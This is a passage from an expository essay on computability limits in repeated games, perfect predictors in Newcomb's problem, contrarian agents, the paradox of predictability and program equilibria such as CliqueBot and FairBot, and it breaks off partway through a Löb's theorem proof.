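An opponent has no computable best reply only if it sets infinitely many questions and no single program can answer them all. A single hard question, such as whether Antihydra halts, is not enough, because some one-line program gives the right answer. An opponent can also be hard to predict and still have a computable best reply. No algorithm can decide for every version of Sleeper whether it ever defects, but Sleeper's moves don't depend on the other player's, so always defecting is a best reply to it.

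The following opponent for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which I will call Examiner, is based on one of Dargaj and Simonsen's constructions. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests, and the test in round 2ᵗ is about program t:

- If program t halts on the input t and returns 0, the player must cooperate.
- If program t halts on the input t and returns anything else, the player must defect.
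- If program t never halts on the input t, either move is acceptable.

In all other rounds, the player must cooperate. Examiner starts by cooperating. Before each move, it rechecks all the tests so far, running each program for as many steps as there have been rounds. If it finds a wrong answer, or a defection in an ordinary round, it defects from then on. Examiner is an ordinary program that always outputs a move, because each check takes a limited number of steps. A polynomially clocked machine could play Examiner's strategy.

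A player that passes every test and cooperates in the ordinary rounds averages 3. The tests don't affect this average because they become increasingly rare, with only 19 in the first million rounds. A player that Examiner catches averages at most 1, since Examiner defects forever afterwards. Passing every test is therefore a best response.

No program can do this. For any program P that plays against Examiner, we can write another program that takes a number n, simulates their game up to round 2ⁿ, and returns 0 if P defects in that round and 1 if P cooperates. This program always halts, and it has some number k in the list. If P defects in test k, program k returns 0 on input k, so P should have cooperated. If P cooperates, program k returns 1, so P should have defected. P fails the test in both cases, and Examiner detects this after finitely many rounds. Every program therefore averages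 at most 1 against Examiner, although a player with a halting oracle could average 3.

Logicians call the two sets of programs in this proof, those that return 0 on their own number and those that return something else, recursively inseparable. This means that no algorithm can always halt, answer "yes" for every member of the first set and answer "no" for every member of the second. Every wrong answer about a member of either set concerns a program that halts, so Examiner eventually detects it. Testing whether program t halts would not work, because a player could answer "it halts" every time. Examiner could never detect that this answer was wrong, since no number of steps would confirm that the program runs forever.

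Discounting makes such an opponent harder to design, because Examiner may take so long to discover a wrong answer that the punishment barely affects the player's total payoff. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) nevertheless proves that in a large class of discounted games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some Turing machines have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

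This matters less in practice with discounting, because a program can get as close as it likes to the best possible score. If each round counts for 90% of the one before, everything after the first 81 rounds is worth less than 0.01 in total. A player can try every sequence of moves for those 81 rounds, choose the best, and play anything afterward. There are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sequences, so this would be slow, but it is computable. With average payoffs, by contrast, no program comes close to the best score against Examiner.

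### Which games allow this?

Dargaj and Simonsen worked out which two-player games have opponents like Examiner under average payoffs. The answer depends on the player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who knows the opponent's action and responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, because the opponent can defect and the player's best response to defection earns 1.

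They proved that, for a player with at least two actions, some opponent program has a best response but no computable one exactly when some cell of the payoff table gives the player more than the minmax payoff. The same condition determines whether some opponent has no best response at all. Checking it takes one pass through the table. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition, because the player's highest payoff, 5, is above the minmax payoff.

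Rock-Paper-Scissors does not meet this condition. If a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who knows the opponent's next move can always win, so the minmax payoff is 1, which is also the highest possible payoff. The best response is to run the opponent's program in each round and play whatever beats its move. This takes hardly more computation than the opponent uses, and the opponent cannot punish the player later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicting the next move is not enough, because the player's own move can affect every later round.

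The theorem covers only deterministic strategies. Real players of Rock-Paper-Scissors try to be random, and if a program picks among the three moves with equal probability, no opponent can beat it on average, even after reading its code. Dargaj and Simonsen left randomised strategies for future work.

An opponent that punishes mistakes forever, as Examiner does, may also hurt itself, and Knoblauch's result did not require the opponent's strategy to be part of an equilibrium. Dargaj and Simonsen showed that it can be, provided that the player has at least two actions and some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives the player more than the minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Examiner and a player who passes every test both average 3. If the player also responds to any unexpected defection by defecting forever, Examiner can't gain by changing its strategy. Only Examiner's strategy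 in this equilibrium is a program, since no program can pass every test.

In a game called Deadlock, opponents with no computable best response exist, but never as part of a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's minmax payoff is 2, and a player can earn more only if the opponent accepts less than it could guarantee itself. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating to catch a stag, the minmax payoff is 1 and both players can earn 3 in equilibrium, so such opponents can be part of one.

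### Limited opponents

If the opponent is a finite automaton, a best response always exists and an algorithm can find it. The player needs to track only the opponent's current state, because that state determines how the opponent will respond to any future moves. With average payoffs, the player must find the loop through the opponent's states that has the highest average payoff per round.

For example, one eleven-state agent defects only when its opponent has just defected ten times in a row. The best response is to repeat nine defections followed by one cooperation, which earns 5 nine times and 3 once, an average of 4.8. Defecting ten times and then cooperating while the agent defects would average only about 4.55.

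The best response to an automaton can itself be an automaton, but Nachbar and Zame point out that there may be no automaton that can find the best response to every automaton it is given, although a Turing machine always can. They proved that if all players are Turing machines, players still can't always find their best responses with the same kind of machine they use to play.

In 1988 Itzhak Gilboa studied how long the computation takes. It is fast when the number of players is fixed but hard when the number of opponents can grow, because the player has to consider every combination of the opponents' states. Twenty opponents with eleven states each have about 6.7 × 10²⁰ combinations.

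A similar problem arises with a single opponent if the player isn't sure which automaton it is. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, showed that finding a best response, or checking whether a given automaton is one, then takes more than polynomial time in general. Both tasks take polynomial time if the number of automata the opponent might be is known in advance.

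Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, considered opponents more powerful than automata but still limited in time or memory. They first looked at polynomially clocked opponents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Deciding whether the player can earn at least a given total against such an opponent is in NP, because a list of moves that earns the total proves that the player can.

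The proof that the question is NP-complete turns SAT into a question about a game. For the formula "(x or y) and (not y) and (not x or z)" and a game of ten rounds, the opponent defects in the first three rounds and reads the player's moves as values for x, y and z, with cooperation meaning true and defection meaning false. If these values make the formula true, the opponent cooperates in the remaining seven rounds. Otherwise it keeps defecting.

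The second part of the formula requires y to be false. The first part then requires x to be true, and the third requires z to be true. The player should therefore open with C, D, C, which earns 0, 1 and 0 against three defections. Defecting in the next seven rounds earns 35 more, for a total of 36. If the player opens any other way, the opponent defects in all ten rounds and the player can earn at most 10. The player can therefore earn at least 11 exactly when some values make the formula true.

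With three variables, the player can try all eight openings, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. The opponent still only has to check one set of values, which is quick. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can find a best response to every opponent of this kind. A best response is easy to play once it has been found, because it is just a list of moves.

A player with a fast method for the yes-or-no question could also use it to find the best moves. It would first narrow down the highest total it could earn, then fix its moves one at a time, checking after each that this total was still possible. Chen and colleagues also showed that giving the opponent more computing power makes the player's task harder. If the opponent can consult an oracle for NP problems, finding the highest total is complete for a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP.

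The second kind of opponent has limited memory. In each round, it computes its move and the new contents of its memory from the old contents and the player's last move. The game can last for exponentially many rounds, so even writing down a list of moves may take too long. Finding the highest total the player can earn is PSPACE-complete. In the proof, the opponent simulates a memory-limited machine that sometimes has two possible next steps, and the player's moves determine which one it takes. If the machine reaches an accepting state, the opponent cooperates for the rest of the game, so a best response must steer the machine to such a state if possible.

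A player with somewhat more memory than the opponent can compute its best response, although this may take a very long time. But Chen and colleagues proved, under a plausible assumption about complexity classes, that the memory needed to play a best response can exceed the opponent's by more than any constant factor. The player may need this much because, besides keeping track of the opponent's memory, it needs a rule for choosing a move in each of the opponent's many possible states, and this rule may have no short description.

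### When both players are limited

If each player knows the other has limited computing power, different pairs of strategies can be in equilibrium. Chen and colleagues call a pair of programs an equilibrium for a class of machines if neither player can gain by switching to another program in the class.

A new equilibrium can arise when one player lets the other choose between mutual cooperation and a series of tests. Suppose that in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player cooperates in round one. If the second player also cooperates, both continue to cooperate, and either punishes a defection by defecting forever. The second player then averages a payoff of 3 per round. If the second player defects in round one, the first player sets the same tests as Examiner but lets the second player defect freely in the ordinary rounds. The second player would average 5 by passing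 every test, but at most 1 after failing one.

No program can pass every test, so a second player that is a program does best by choosing the easy game. The first player can't gain by changing its strategy either. Their strategies are therefore an equilibrium among programs, but not among players without computational limits, because the second player would then take the exam.

The same idea works with time limits if the tests are too hard for machines with a lower limit but not for those with a higher one. Chen and colleagues proved that, for suitable pairs of time limits, each limit has equilibria that the other lacks. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* likewise counts only deviations that a polynomial-time player could compute. Its players can also remember a few coin tosses from earlier rounds, which lets them use cryptography to coordinate during the game.

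Limits can also make cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Unlimited players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards, so cooperating in the round before brings no reward either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. An automaton that uses its states to follow a complicated pattern of play may have too few left to count down to the last round.

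Halpern describes two results on how many states this takes. In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed, roughly, that if both players in an n-round game are automata with between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that if both automata have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. But if even one of them has fewer than about 2^(n/132) states and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both average more than 2.9.

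## Is a perfect predictor coherent if the agent can respond to it?

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a powerful predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing.

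| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The usual argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. One-boxers usually reply that if the predictor is never wrong, they leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. A separate question is whether such a predictor could exist when the player may try to outwit it.

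### Does Newcomb's problem assume a solution to the halting problem?

In online discussions of the puzzle, people sometimes argue that a perfect predictor would have to solve the halting problem. A player's strategy could be to work out what the predictor did and then do the opposite. To predict this player by simulation, the predictor must simulate the player simulating the predictor, and so on without end. So no predictor can be right about every strategy a player might use.

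If the player can be any program, the diagonal argument shows that no program can predict every player correctly, because one possible player runs the predictor on the player's own text and does the opposite of the prediction.

The replies point out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to be right only about the player in front of it, not about every program. The player also has to choose within some time limit, whether an hour or its own lifetime, so the predictor can treat it as a clocked machine and simulate it up to that limit. One reply adds that if the simulated player still hasn't chosen by then, the predictor can leave the box empty.

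The predictor may also have far more computing power than the player. A player that tries to simulate such a predictor runs out of time before learning the prediction. Someone defending the argument objected that the player's computing power could be arbitrarily large. But for any finite amount, the predictor could have a thousand times more, and the puzzle assumes that the predictor is more powerful.

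If the predictor and the player simulate each other without a limit, neither simulation ends. The predictor moves first, so it never finishes filling the boxes. This scenario is consistent, but it isn't Newcomb's problem because the player never gets to choose.

### An agent that reads the prediction

All these replies assume that the player has to calculate the prediction. They don't help if the player can read it. A contrarian agent obtains the prediction of its action and does something else, which takes two lines:

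```
def contrarian(prediction):
    return "two boxes" if prediction == "one box" else "one box"
```

This program takes two boxes if it receives the prediction "one box", and one box if it receives "two boxes". The predictor must announce one of these, so its prediction will be wrong even if it has unlimited time and a halting oracle. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the program's response to each prediction is already easy to work out.

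Contrary, the program in the halting proof, defeats only the checker whose code it contains, so each checker needs its own Contrary. The two-line contrarian defeats every predictor, because the true answer depends on which answer the predictor gives. No single program can do this for an ordinary yes-or-no question, whose answer is fixed.

The predictor could truthfully announce a rule instead of an action, such as "It will do the opposite of whatever I predict." But a more elaborate contrarian agent can defeat rules too. If the announcement is a program meant to compute the agent's action from the announcement, the agent can run the program on the program's own text and do the opposite of the result.

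Newcomb's problem becomes a case of this kind if both boxes are transparent, because the player can then see the prediction. There are four ways to respond to what is in the box that may hold the million:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Which contents match the player's choice? | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty | $1,000 |
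| One-box | Two-box | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The earnings in the first two rows assume that the predictor is correct. An announcement is correct if the agent responds to it with the predicted action. Mathematicians call such an announcement a fixed point of the agent's response. A player that ignores the boxes' contents has one fixed point, a player that follows whichever prediction it sees has two, and the contrarian has none.

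Gary Drescher's version of the transparent problem avoids the difficulty because the predictor has to predict only what the player would do on seeing a full box. It fills the box if the player would one-box. There is a correct prediction for each of the four players. The contrarian would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box and earns nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it was about how the contrarian would respond to a full box, which it never saw.

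A million dollars in $100 bills weighs about ten kilograms, so a player who may lift the opaque box before choosing can tell whether it holds the money, just as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers were discussing contrarians in connection with determinism before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature at one moment, and could analyse them, would see the whole future. But if a person or machine can defy any prediction, it seems such an intellect could fail even in a deterministic universe.

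Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a perfect predictor would fail even if it kept its predictions secret. He assumed that the person being predicted chooses rationally between alternatives and gains more from falsifying the prediction than from picking the best alternative over the worst. He also assumed that the person knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out what it implies before having to choose.

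Suppose the predictor's information implied that the person would pick a certain alternative. The person would work this out and pick another, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concluded that true information cannot imply any prediction of the choice. Someone could still explain the choice afterwards, which Scriven thought was all that determinism requires. A computer could be either the predictor or the chooser, and Scriven thought it followed that psychologists could never predict all the behaviour of other psychologists.

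The following year, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected that the argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the person can both have enough time and computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure matters only if it had enough to finish, and the person can defy the prediction only by repeating the predictor's calculation. But how much each needs depends on how much the other has. If the predictor has to follow every step the person takes, and the person has to follow every step the predictor takes and then do the opposite, each needs more steps than the other, so they can't both finish.

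"Both can do enough calculation to finish" is therefore ambiguous. For any person with limited resources, some predictor could do enough, and for any predictor with limited resources, some person could. It doesn't follow that there is a pair in which both can, and Lewis and Richardson take the strange conclusion as a reason to think there isn't. In their view, Scriven has shown that every predictor has someone it can't predict, not that someone is unpredictable to every predictor. The time hierarchy argument has the same structure, since it gives each time-limited predictor an agent that runs slightly longer.

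Lewis and Richardson also considered a person who can postpone the choice until the calculation is done, however long it takes. If the person can calculate without limit, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops. They did not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

Their objection works against secret predictions, but the two-line contrarian doesn't have to repeat anyone's calculation. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) therefore returned to announced predictions. In its version, the predictor must write down a number P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time, and the agent takes an action A at a later fixed time. The prediction is correct if P = A. If the agent reads P and does the opposite, then A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible. A faster predictor doesn't help, because the agent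 always has time to read the number and react.

Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer, and the agent does the opposite of what is written. The predictor writes 0 and the agent does 1. Everyone can foresee this, including the predictor, but if it wrote 1 instead, the agent would do 0. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that Scriven confused having information that implies the agent's action with being able to announce that action correctly. The predictor has such information, as determinism requires, but it cannot announce what the agent will do and still be right.

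They distinguish external predictors from embedded ones. An external predictor is outside the universe, and its prediction affects nothing inside. The laws and starting conditions fix both P and A, so it can work out A and predict it. An embedded predictor's announcement is a physical event that the laws and starting conditions have already fixed. Since P and A are both already settled, nothing guarantees that they are equal. Embedded prediction often works anyway because the prediction has almost no effect on its subject, as when someone calculates Jupiter's orbit.

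Rummens and Cuypers go too far when they add that there will generally be no correct prediction if an action depends on the prediction. With two possible actions, three of the four possible responses have a fixed point, as the transparent boxes show. With n possible actions, the share of responses without one is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which never exceeds about 37%. A predictor that can freely choose what to announce will therefore often find a correct prediction, unless the agent is trying to prevent this.

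### Can anyone inside the universe know enough?

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Such a box is easy to build, and Ismael concludes that determinism doesn't imply that something inside the universe could predict everything.

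In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines what happens next, because an unlisted object might exert a force. The predictor would also have to know that the list is complete, which nobody inside the universe can observe. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, but a signal sent now from anywhere within a light-second, about 300,000 kilometres, could still affect what happens here one second from now. The predictor can't yet know what is happening in most of that region, because light from there hasn't arrived.

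These points show that nobody can be certain of the future, but they don't fully explain why the predictor fails against the box. It would also fail in a sealed room that nothing from outside could reach in time. Dorst makes a similar reply in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* to people who blame imprecise measurement. Small errors in the data grow over time and ruin long-range forecasts, but the box may respond while the predictor's data are still good enough. The box could flash green whenever a lever is within a certain range, so that small errors don't matter.

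Ismael's second explanation does cover the sealed room. To predict what the box will do, the predictor must know what input the box will get, which is the prediction itself. It must therefore predict its own prediction, and each time it does so it has to change its answer. A predictor faces the same problem if someone asks, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If the question is instead "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is true. Ismael compares making a decision to answering this second question. Other people may struggle to predict what I will decide, but I can't be wrong about it, because my decision makes the answer true.

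Ismael also rejects Seth Lloyd's proposal that the feeling of free will comes from the halting problem and from having no quicker way to find out what one will decide than to decide. Ismael argues that a solution to the halting problem wouldn't help, because someone who learned the result of a perfect simulation could still act against it.

Victor Gijsbers disagreed, arguing in 2021 that undecidability is at the root of every version of the paradox. Rummens replied in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) that some versions contain nothing undecidable. The two-line contrarian supports Rummens, because if the predictor announces "one box" by default, we can quickly work out everything that happens. Undecidability matters when the agent has to calculate the prediction for itself.

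It is logically impossible for a predictor to know the laws and the state of the universe, feed its prediction into a working contrarian device, and be right. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin see nothing further to explain, just as Turing's successors saw nothing to explain in the impossibility of a perfect halting-checker. Dorst thinks the paradox needs a deeper explanation, because he finds it mysterious that a device in someone's future could limit what that person knows now. He proposes that laws of nature are only patterns in everything that ever happens, an idea Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. The laws then depend partly on future events, so a predictor with such a device in its future cannot already know them.

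This is a large claim about the laws of nature, and a simpler answer seems to be available. As Rummens points out, a predictor can store the correct prediction in its memory, where it is both physical and true, but can't reveal it. So the device limits what a predictor can both know and truthfully announce to it, but doesn't have to limit what anyone knows. Rummens also notes that a predictor who acts on a secret prediction may give it away, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does if the player can lift the box.

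### When one side can simulate the other

Whether a perfect predictor can exist therefore depends on what the predictor and the agent can each access. In the table, every agent is a program that always makes a choice, and a perfect predictor must answer before the agent acts.

| Situation | For which agents can a perfect predictor exist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is hidden and the agent cannot work it out | All | The predictor can run the agent to the end |
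| The agent sees the prediction (transparent boxes) | Some | The agent's response must have a fixed point |
| The agent can simulate the predictor | Some | The agent may do the opposite of the result, or may ignore it |
| The predictor can simulate the agent in secret | All that stay within a limit the predictor can afford to simulate | The agent runs out of time before it can copy the prediction |
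| Each simulates the other to the end | None | Neither simulation finishes |

The last row applies only to simulation. Two programs can sometimes predict each other by reasoning about each other's code instead, as the next section explains.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can end up worse off because it can simulate its predictor. Suppose the predictor can run for a million steps and the agent for a billion. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and finds out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this from a short argument about the agent's code, without simulating a billion steps, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent earns $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken one box and earned $1,000,000.

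This puzzle is known as Agent Simulates Predictor. The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the outcome depends on what each side can prove as well as on how much it can compute. In the post's models, both sides search for proofs, one with unlimited time and the other only up to a certain proof length. The side with unlimited time uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The limited side uses ZFC, a much stronger axiom system for set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves about whole numbers is true, while PA cannot prove the same about ZFC.

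In both models, the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions earns $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

Suppose the predictor uses PA and the agent uses ZFC. The agent's search is limited, so it will finish, and PA can verify the whole run step by step. ZFC can prove this, and also that everything PA proves about the agent is true. So the agent can prove that it will one-box if and only if PA proves that it will, which is also when the box is full. One-boxing therefore earns $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that anything earns more, so it takes one box, PA proves that it does, and the box is full.

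If they swap systems, the predictor has the limited search, and the agent can verify all of it in PA. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing earns $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that two-boxing earns $1,000 and finds nothing better, so it takes both boxes in either case. The predictor proves in ZFC that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty, so the agent earns only $1,000.

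A comment on the post suggests that two-boxing may be the right choice in the second model, because PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. An agent that can't rule out errors by the predictor has less reason to rely on it.

The predictor in the second model is right about the agent, which is not contrarian. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) links this puzzle to the diagonal argument. The agent two-boxes if it works out that the predictor expects it to one-box, so the prediction "one box" can never be correct, even though the agent would be richer if it were. One suggestion in the forum discussions is that a powerful agent should decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that a weaker predictor can follow its reasoning.

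This suggestion makes more sense if the rules say what happens when prediction fails. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box, and leaves it empty if it predicts two-boxing or reaches no conclusion. The predictor then only has to be sound, meaning that any prediction it makes is correct, and it can sometimes reach no conclusion. An agent that simulates the predictor and does the opposite gets nothing, because the predictor never proves that this agent will one-box, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent responds by taking only that box. Under this rule, an agent willing to one-box gets the million dollars only if the predictor can predict that choice.

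### Predicting from past actions

A contrarian can also defeat a predictor that has never seen its code. Suppose that a predictor sees an agent's past actions, each of them C or D, and must predict the next. If the predictor is a program that always answers, we can write this agent:

```
def defiant(past_actions):
    if predictor(past_actions) == "C":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The predictor is wrong in every round. For example, a simple predictor might predict whichever action has been more common so far, and C if there is a tie. It predicts C in the first round, so the agent plays D. It then predicts D and the agent plays C, which makes a tie, so the next prediction is C again. The agent alternates between D and C forever. A better predictor would detect this pattern, but it would be wrong in every round about a different agent, one that does the opposite of whatever the better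 predictor predicts.

Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find exact rules for learning from experience. Putnam showed that for any rules a program can follow, another program can generate a regular pattern that someone using those rules would never learn.

In 2006 Shane Legg worked out how long a predictor's program must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor learns a sequence if its predictions are all correct from some point on. The defiant agent's program is only slightly longer than the predictor it contains. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, the agent's program would fit within n bits, and the predictor would fail to learn the agent's sequence. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

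Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this length exist. Such a predictor has a number h built in, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce symbols forever. Before round t, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced t symbols. This takes finitely many steps because at least h programs always get that far. It then finds the first of these h programs, in some fixed order, that matches the agent's actions so far, and predicts that program's next symbol. Eventually the programs that stop producing symbols no longer reach t and the wrong ones no longer match, so from some point on every prediction is correct.

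Finding h is difficult because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program goes on producing symbols forever. Legg proved that for any consistent proof system there is a value of n beyond which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all these sequences, even though such predictors exist for every n.

Prediction is much easier if the agent comes from a known list. Suppose it is one of 1,024 programs, all of which always answer. The predictor can compute the next answer of each program that matches the agent's past answers, and predict the majority answer. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the predictor makes at most ten mistakes, however many rounds there are. An agent that always does the opposite of what this predictor predicts would cause a mistake in every round, so it can't be on the list.

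### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

Newcomb's problem doesn't need a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes, one-boxers earn $1,000,000 × p on average and two-boxers earn $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). One-boxers do better if p is above 50.05%. The argument for two-boxing, that the contents of the box are already fixed, doesn't depend on a perfect predictor either. A predictor that may make mistakes can stop at a deadline and guess, so the halting problem doesn't prevent it from being right about nearly every player it meets.

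A contrarian that sees the prediction always does the opposite, so allowing the predictor some mistakes doesn't help, and neither does having it guess at random. If the agent knows the predictor's method but can't see its random choices, the predictor can be right half the time by tossing a fair coin. No predictor can do better against this agent, because the agent can work out which prediction is more likely and do the opposite.

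The predictor might announce a probability instead of an action. Scriven argued that a contrarian can falsify these predictions just as easily. If it is predicted to choose from a certain group of alternatives r% of the time, it can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because the prediction is then correct. In general, if the agent's probability of acting changes smoothly with the announced probability, some announcement is a fixed point, where the two probabilities are equal. The reflective oracles in the next section use randomness in a similar way.

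Herbert Simon showed that public election forecasts can be exactly right for the same reason. Suppose a candidate would get 66% of the vote without a forecast, and loses one percentage point for every ten points of support that the forecast announces. A forecast of 60% lowers the candidate's vote by six points, to 60%, and is therefore correct. Scriven replied that voters' responses may jump instead of changing smoothly. If a candidate has 52% support but loses five points as soon as a forecast shows the candidate winning, a forecast above 50% produces a result of 47% and a forecast below 50% produces a result of 52%, so no forecast is right.

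An agent can produce such a jump deliberately by one-boxing whenever the announced probability of one-boxing is below 50% and two-boxing otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from what the agent does. The forecaster can do better if the agent has to act before it sees the forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can then be calibrated in the long run against any agent, even one that knows the forecaster's method. If the forecaster is calibrated, the agent one-boxes on about 70% of the occasions when the forecast is about 70%. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If an agent alternates between one-boxing and two-boxing, a forecaster who always says "50%" is calibrated.

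## Can two programs predict each other?

In Newcomb's problem, only one side has to predict the other. When two programs read each other's text before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each may want to know what the other is about to do. This agent tries to find out in the most direct way:

```
def mirror(opponent):
    return run(opponent, own_text())
```

Mirror runs the opponent on Mirror's own text and copies its move. It cooperates with ALWAYS_C and earns 3, and it defects against ALWAYS_D and earns 1. But when Mirror plays a copy of itself, it simulates a Mirror that simulates a Mirror, and so on, and neither player ever moves. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent, because each player would have copied the other correctly, but the simulations never reach a player that moves without looking at the other. (Probe avoids this regress because it simulates its opponent's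 play against ALWAYS_C, not against Probe.)

A halting oracle doesn't help if both players have one, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015).

A time limit ends the regress without producing a prediction. Suppose Mirror stops after simulating a million steps and plays a default move that the programmer chose. Simulating a million steps takes Mirror more than a million steps of its own, so when two Mirrors play, each stops before its simulated opponent reaches the limit. If the default is D, both defect and earn 1. If it is C, both cooperate, but a program that counts to ten million and then defects earns 5 against Mirror, which earns 0.

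### Comparing texts

A program can recognise a copy of itself without running it:

```
def cliquebot(opponent):
    if opponent == own_text():
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Preston McAfee described a program like this in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 1, so neither player can gain by submitting something else. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this situation its name. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs instead of moves. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always halt.

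Tennenholtz also proved that comparing texts can support any outcome in which the players randomise independently and each earns, on average, at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. These outcomes can be fair or lopsided. Suppose both submit a program that, if the texts match, cooperates when it plays for Row and tosses a fair coin when it plays for Column. Row then earns 1.5 on average and Column earns 4. Row still can't gain by submitting a different program, because Column's program would then defect and Row would earn at most 1.

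It works only if the texts match exactly. Both programs defect if one programmer adds a space or a comment, or if one writes in Python and the other in C++. Programmers could agree on a list of acceptable texts, but they would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. A program also cannot reliably check whether the other program behaves as it does, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

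### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied an agent that reasons about its opponent's code instead of running it or comparing it. They call it FairBot:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with fairbot"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here `provable` means that a proof exists in Peano arithmetic (PA). No algorithm can decide this for every statement, so this version of FairBot is a mathematical definition and not yet a program. FairBot cooperates with ALWAYS_C because PA proves that ALWAYS_C cooperates. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot defects against every opponent that defects against it, including ALWAYS_D.

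Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P, where □P means "PA proves P".

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, to show why this is surprising. The claim "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" seems safe, but if PA could prove that claim, it would also prove the hypothesis. PA can therefore prove such a claim only about statements it already proves.

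The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence:

1. Let S be the sentence "if PA proves S, then P".
2. If PA proves S, it can also prove that it does, and from these two facts it can derive P. PA can follow this argument, so it proves "if PA proves S, then PA proves P".
3. By assumption, PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". With the previous step, this gives "if PA proves S, then P".
4. That sentence is S, so PA has proved S.
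5. PA can therefore derive P, as in step 2.

Now let two programmers write their own versions of FairBot. Let A stand for "the first cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
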